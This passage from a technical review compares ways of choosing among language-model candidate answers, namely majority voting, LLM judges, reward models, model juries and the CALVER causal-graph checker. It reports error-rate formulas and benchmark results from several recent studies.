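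If a checker gives a score, its operator can adjust the passing score for a stronger generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of a Llama model. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's errors more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's errors more often, about the number expected by chance. A test that returns only pass or fail has no passing score to adjust, so the operator has to write better tests.

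### Asking the judge again

An operator who doubts a judge's verdict might ask for several verdicts on the same candidate and take the majority. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so extra calls lower it exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

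Voting can do this because it makes the verdict that most calls would give more likely. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers on three calls out of four, and the other 40% on one call in 20. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. Suppose also that the judge always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change how many correct answers it accepts. If the generator is right 40% of the time, voting lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, voting raises the share of correct answers accepted from 60% to 100%. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the judge also accepts more wrong answers.

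Iyengar compared one call with nine, choosing at random among eight language model judges for each call:

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling | unchanged at about 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

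On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so another judge usually made the same mistake. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less consistent, and voting removed many of them. Even there, if each judge call costs as much as generating an answer, making nine calls on every candidate leaves less money for generating candidates and scored 3.8 points lower than the best way to spend the same budget.

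A stricter rule is to return a candidate only if every call accepts it. If the verdicts were independent, three calls would cut a false acceptance rate of 10% to 0.1%. But if 2% of wrong answers always pass, more calls cannot bring the rate below 2%. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, this limits the share of returned answers that are correct to about 96%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes these as errors that the generator tends to make and the verifier fails to catch. A verifier may do well on random errors and still miss many of these.

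Repeating a check written in ordinary code is pointless. A perturbation test that misses a wrong unit will miss it every time.

### Saving an expert's time

A mathematical proof needs valid steps as well as a correct conclusion. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and found invalid steps in many of them. The gap between the share of correct answers and the share of valid solutions persisted as the pool of candidate solutions grew. It was especially large when a problem counted as solved if any candidate had the correct final answer, so this measure of coverage can overstate how many problems have a valid solution.

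If no program can check a proof, an expert may have to read it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) consider problems where valid solutions are rare and experts have little time. Because a false rejection may lose a discovery, whereas a false acceptance takes up some of an expert's reading time, they limit the share of valid solutions that the checker may reject. Within that limit, they try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

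The average number of solutions an expert must read to find one valid solution is

1 + (1 − p)f/(pt) = s/a,

which is the ceiling from the success formula turned upside down. In Stroebl and colleagues' setting, wrong programs that pass the tests go straight into use, so false acceptances are the error to fear. Here an expert catches them, and the formula gives the cost of doing so.

The OSVerify system first splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has a language model look for errors in each part and in the whole. The model then judges each proposed error separately, 16 times, as substantial, minor or not real. The system rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold. The idea is that finding an error in a long proof is harder than deciding whether a particular objection is right.

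The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The voting method had the same model judge each whole solution 16 times. All three rows use gpt-oss-120b, which Nie and colleagues chose because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably.

| Invalid solutions rejected | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | FirstProof (research problems) |
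|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained error judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

If 1% of candidate solutions were valid, an expert with no filter would read about 100 solutions for each valid one. If the rejection rates from the Putnam problems held, with 5% of valid solutions lost, the expert would read about 65 after voting, 32 after OSVerify and 12 after the trained judge. Increasing the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 left the rejection rate unchanged on the research problems and slightly lowered it on the Putnam problems.

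Each set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows just one or two. The valid Putnam solutions were official and the invalid ones came from language models, so the two groups may differ in more than correctness. Nie and colleagues also used the test solutions to choose the thresholds in the table, which an operator can't do in advance.

In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 valid test solutions and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting could not reject any solutions under the same limit. Setting a threshold this way requires only valid examples, because the limit applies only to valid solutions, but it doesn't show how many invalid solutions will be accepted.

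Nie and colleagues also applied the system, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints by OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main results still held after corrections.

### Measuring again when the generator changes

A checker's error rates can change when an operator upgrades the generator. Suppose the upgrade raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, with t still at 0.9. If f stays at 0.1, the ceiling rises from 79% to 93%. If f rises to 0.3 because the new model's errors are harder to detect, the ceiling reaches only 82%. The operator should therefore measure the checker's error rates again whenever the generator changes, as Iyengar recommends.

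Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, starts with a small pilot in which someone labels a set of the generator's answers as right or wrong. The program then uses the success formula to choose how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much checking to do. On tasks outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

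The pilot has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software agents to predict how many problems newer ones would solve, forecasts from small pilots were far too low. Averaging a judge's error rates over all questions was also misleading, because the rates varied with question difficulty. On GPQA with 64 candidates, the averaged rates predicted that nine judge calls would add 10 points, but the real gain was 4.8.

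A checker is harder to test when its generator is good, because the generator produces few wrong answers. If a checker accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 140 samples from a generator that is right 30% of the time, but about 2,000 from one that is right 95% of the time. An operator who only needs to know the ceiling can instead label a random sample of accepted answers and use the share that are correct to estimate a/s directly.

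## Checks, votes, judges and reward models on the same candidates

Labelling the answers a checker accepts shows how good the checker is, but not whether a vote, a judge or a reward model would have chosen better. To compare these methods fairly, researchers collect a fixed pool of candidates for each question and have every method choose from it. If each method generated its own candidates, one might do better only because it had a better prompt or more samples.

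In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini plan disaster-response work by chaining specialized tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. A tree-search method found a correct plan for 153 of 183 tasks, while ordinary sampling found one for 139. But this comparison was misleading because the tree search also used a different prompt. With that prompt, ordinary sampling found a correct plan for 154 tasks.

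When every selector chooses from the same frozen pool of candidates, none can score higher than the pool's coverage, the share of problems for which it contains a correct answer. This comparison leaves out methods that write new answers, so a program that solves the problem directly can do better than any selector.

### How valid answers split a vote

If a question has several valid answers, each gets only part of the support, and one invalid answer can win the vote. Vaidya and colleagues make this precise in a *validity fragmentation theorem*. Suppose the samples are independent, and one invalid answer is more probable than each valid answer by at least δ. If the model can give m different valid answers, then for K samples

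P(the vote returns a valid answer) ≤ m × e^(−Kδ²/2).

This limit falls towards zero as K grows. In their example, four valid answers have a probability of 15% each and one invalid answer has 40%, so a single sample is valid 60% of the time. A vote among eight samples is valid only about 36% of the time if ties go to the answer that appeared first. With 200 samples, the theorem implies a figure below 1%. A checker that recognises valid answers needs only one valid answer among the samples, and eight samples include at least one 99.9% of the time.

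Two valid answers with probability 30% each would lose a vote to an invalid answer with probability 40%. But if any single valid answer is more probable than every invalid one, a large enough vote will return a valid answer, even when there are several.

For one question in CLEAR, the benchmark of causal-graph problems, any set of variables that separates Q from O was a correct answer. Three candidates gave three different valid sets, but {G} won the vote because two candidates gave it. {G} is invalid because G is a collider between Q and O.

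### Selectors compared on CLEAR

Vaidya and colleagues compared selectors on 1,111 pools of up to eight candidates, drawn from 126 CLEAR problems. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, generated the candidates.

| Selector | Valid answer selected |
|---|---|
| CALVER without its validity test | 23.5% |
| First candidate | 24.8% |
| LLM judge | 27.4% |
| Model's confidence in its own answer | 30.1% |
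| Reward model | 30.5% |
| Majority vote | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Best possible choice | 51.8% |

CALVER beat the vote by 11.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.8 to 14.9.

The reward model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it received each candidate's reasoning without the problem statement. In a second run, the researchers included the problem, and the model's accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 25.7%, about the same as the vote (25.8%) and well below CALVER (38.7%). The figures in this run are lower because the researchers regraded the pools.

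They also tried a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on a separate, harder set of 498 problems, where only 23.1% of the pools held a valid answer. It wrote sensible criticisms, such as naming a backdoor path that a candidate had missed, but it selected a valid answer only 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a vote. The paper concludes that a larger judge doesn't close the gap to CALVER, but it gives no CALVER score for these pools, so the experiment shows only that this judge was no better than voting.

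A small model trained to predict the scores of the checker, CALVER, also failed. On questions about treatment effects, it chose the right answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a vote and 79.9% for CALVER. Its typical error was less than one point on the scale from 0 to 6, but that is enough to rank a wrong trace above a right one.

### Repairs, new errors and larger pools

CALVER's advantage came from pools where the vote favored an invalid answer. Of the 576 CLEAR pools with at least one valid answer, 226 had an invalid answer as the clear winner of the vote, and CALVER still selected a valid one in 68.6% of these. In the other 350, the vote was right 82.0% of the time and CALVER did 3.4 points worse.

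Altogether, CALVER corrected 197 of the vote's errors and introduced 54 new ones. All 54 came from the group of 350, where it corrected only 42. Trusting the vote would therefore be slightly more accurate in those pools, but an operator can't identify them without knowing the answers.

CALVER's lead over voting also grew with more samples. For the version of Qwen trained to write six-slot traces, CALVER's accuracy rose from 29.9% with two samples to 57.9% with 32. Voting's accuracy rose from 22.2% to 32.5% and did not improve over the last 16 samples, so the lead grew from 7.7 to 25.4 points. With the untrained version, voting kept improving, from 15.9% to 37.6%, and the lead grew only from 5.5 to 10.3 points. The theorem predicts that voting will get worse with more samples on questions where an invalid answer leads, but more votes still help on other questions.

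### Other graphs and logic puzzles

The advantage carried over to ten published causal networks. On 410 questions that asked for a valid adjustment set, the vote was right 39.8% of the time and CALVER 56.8%. The gain was nearly 30 points on two networks and zero on three. On those three, CALVER's top-scoring candidates for each question were either all valid or all invalid, so choosing among them made no difference.

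On the logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, CALVER's approach raised accuracy from 26% to 63% with four speakers, a larger gain than on any of the ten networks. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the gain can't be explained by votes splitting between valid answers. On yes/no questions about treatment effects, the checker scored 13.7 points higher than a vote, after the researchers excluded effects too close to zero for its tolerance.

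These results don't fit the paper's advice that voting is good enough when the right answer is nearly unique. A wrong answer can win the vote because there are several valid answers, but it can also win for other reasons. Whatever the reason, a checker can help if the candidates include a right answer and the popular wrong one fails the check.

On CausalGraph2LLM, which tests whether models can read causal graphs in five formats, CALVER raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, from 55.6% to 58.3%. Accuracy rose 4.8 points on questions about mediators and 0.8 points on questions about the reach of an intervention. On CLadder and Corr2Cause, two benchmarks of yes/no causal questions, CALVER and the vote scored within two points of each other.

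An external check doesn't help much if most wrong answers satisfy it. Li and Hai's tests of optimization models did only as well as voting for this reason. Chen and colleagues had a similar result with checks on how tools connect. These checks never removed the last correct plan from a pool, but many wrong plans passed them. For example, a plan could send the wrong image to a landslide-mapping tool and still satisfy every interface rule. On 10–19% of tasks, a vote among the plans that passed picked a wrong plan when a correct one was available. In 57 of 60 such failures the researchers examined, the winning plan used a wrong tool or passed the wrong information between tools.

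### When the checker and the grader apply the same test

The CLEAR comparison is circular because CALVER's validity test and the grading program apply the same rule to the same graph. A selector that used only this rule would find a valid answer in every pool that had one and score 51.8%. CALVER scores less because its other checks can rank an invalid answer in a tidy trace above a valid answer in an untidy one. The shared rule still made CALVER likely to win, and the size of its lead depends largely on how many valid answers the other selectors missed.

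Vaidya and colleagues argue that using one criterion for both purposes isolates the effect of the selection rule. This is reasonable because an operator with a trusted graph could run the same test without an answer key. But the operator could also find a valid set with an ordinary graph algorithm, without a language model. The same problem applies to the ten networks when the question supplies the graph.

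Other experiments keep the checker and the grader apart:

- *Networks described in prose.* CALVER scores each candidate on the graph that the candidate proposes, and the grader uses the original graph, which no selector sees. The gains reported earlier came only from texts that passed a filter for recoverable graphs. When the researchers relaxed this filter for the two less direct styles of text, the gains fell from 14.2 and 17.6 points to 12.7 and 14.7.
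- *Logic puzzles.* The checker uses the candidate's translation of the puzzle, and the grader uses the published solution. The gains were 16 to 37 points.
- *Do-calculus expressions.* A separate prover tests whether it can derive each candidate's expression, and the grader compares the selected one with the intended answer. The only baseline was the first candidate.
- *Treatment effects.* CALVER recalculates the effect from the supplied probabilities, and the grader uses the exact effect. When the graph is correct and the adjustment is valid, the two numbers are equal, so this separation is weaker than it looks.

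The prose networks and the puzzles are the best evidence that checking candidates helps, because in those tasks the checker can approve a wrong answer if the model misreads the problem.

### Stronger judges

The judges in the CALVER study were weak by current standards. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, to choose among four answers from much smaller models. In one version, the judge filled in a checklist by quoting the facts each solution relied on and marking whether the solution used them correctly. In another, the judge reasoned freely. The researchers also had the small models complete the checklist for their own answers.

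| Accuracy of the selected answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model with checklist | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Stronger judge with checklist | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Stronger judge, free reasoning | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The stronger judge did better without the checklist. Splitting a judgment into small, explicit checks doesn't make it an external test if a language model still decides each one.

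The small models made things worse because their approval was too weak a sign that an answer was right. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. Choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer is justified only if the judge approves right answers at least about 32 times as often as wrong ones. With the checklist, the small models approved their own right answers only 1.6 times as often as their wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5.

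Half of the test problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to approve, which could have favoured it, but its free judgments still beat the vote by 4.5 to 13.2 points on the untouched originals. A more important gap is that Agrawal and colleagues didn't have the judge answer the questions itself. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this kind of alternative on 150 competition problems. Letting a stronger model's answers overrule a weak model's vote over 16 samples was less accurate than taking a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone. Only 43% of wrong votes came from pools containing the right answer, so no selector could have corrected the rest.

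A judge doesn't always have to be stronger than the generator. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank its own answers in 81,390 frozen pools of eight. A majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. A vote that gave more weight to highly ranked candidates was right about 70.9% of the time.

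The judge helped most when right answers were present but outnumbered. When more than 62.5% but not all of the model's answers to a question were right, using the judge's first choice lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The judge's lead over voting also shrank from 13.5 points with two candidates to no measurable lead with 14. In the disaster-planning study, where the vote was usually right, a judge given the tool specifications corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones.

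Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that when a model scored its own candidates more times, its rankings became more stable, but it still placed some wrong answers above right ones. A cross-model jury avoids some of these errors by having other models solve the problem. When Liu repeated the jury experiment with candidates from DeepSeek-V3.2, the jury beat the generator's own vote by 6.6 points on GPQA.

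### What is unknown about frontier models

Models of 7 to 32 billion parameters generated the candidates in the main CALVER comparisons. CALVER still outperformed voting at the upper end of this range, selecting a valid answer on CLEAR 62.4% of the time with candidates from Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 48.7% for a vote. But Qwen2.5-32B is also a 2024 model, and nobody has published the same comparison with candidates from current frontier models.

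Those models may solve such small graph problems so reliably that the choice of selector makes no difference. Their scores on existing causal benchmarks don't show whether they do. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on CLadder. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models had probably learned patterns in the wording of the benchmark's questions.

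Selecting among several attempts could still help frontier models on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of agent tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that the chance of at least one success in five attempts exceeds the single-attempt rate by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Reasoning may also make voting less reliable when a model is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared several models with reasoning on and off, and two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. It is not yet known whether a graph check would catch the causal errors that frontier models still make.

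### Costs and required information

| Selector | What it needs besides the candidates | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A way to tell whether two answers are the same | Almost none |
| Reward model | A model trained to score answers | One pass per candidate |
| LLM judge | A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones | From one call per question to several per candidate |
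| Cross-model jury | Several models with different errors | One full solution per model |
| CALVER | A graph, a precise question and traces in the six-slot format | 1–8 milliseconds per candidate |

The amount of computation a judge needs depends on how the operator uses it. Agrawal and colleagues called their judge only when the four samples disagreed, which increased the number of tokens by 21% to 69%. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a judge that writes a long assessment of every candidate several times can use more computation than generating the candidates. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, judging cost at most 39 cents per 1,000 additional right answers in pools of up to six candidates, but $6.28 in pools of 14.

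CALVER's checks added about 7% to the computation needed to generate eight candidates. That figure excludes the work of building a trustworthy graph, which may take an expert far longer than reading the answers. Models also have to write traces that the checker can parse. In one control, the gain over a vote was 5.0 points for a model without special training and 10.4 to 18.5 points for models trained on the format.

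If software can extract the constraint reliably, the operator may not need candidates. In the earlier comparison on texts that described causal mechanisms, CALVER found a correct answer in every pool that contained one. Extracting a single graph and solving it still did better, because the solver could produce answers that were not in the pool.

| Situation | Method the evidence favours | Main reason for caution |
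|---|---|---|
| One right answer | A majority vote if the right answer is usually the most common; an exact check if one exists and popular errors often win | Agreement alone doesn't show which case applies |
| Many valid answers and a trusted constraint | Check each candidate, or compute a valid answer directly if a solver can | The largest comparison used small models and graded answers with the checker's own rule |
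| Reliable extraction of the constraint from text | Extract it once and solve | One misreading can make the answer wrong |
| No available constraint | Use the strongest affordable model to answer; to choose among existing candidates, combine votes with a tested judge's ranking, or use a jury of different models | Judges can overturn right majorities, and different models can share an error |
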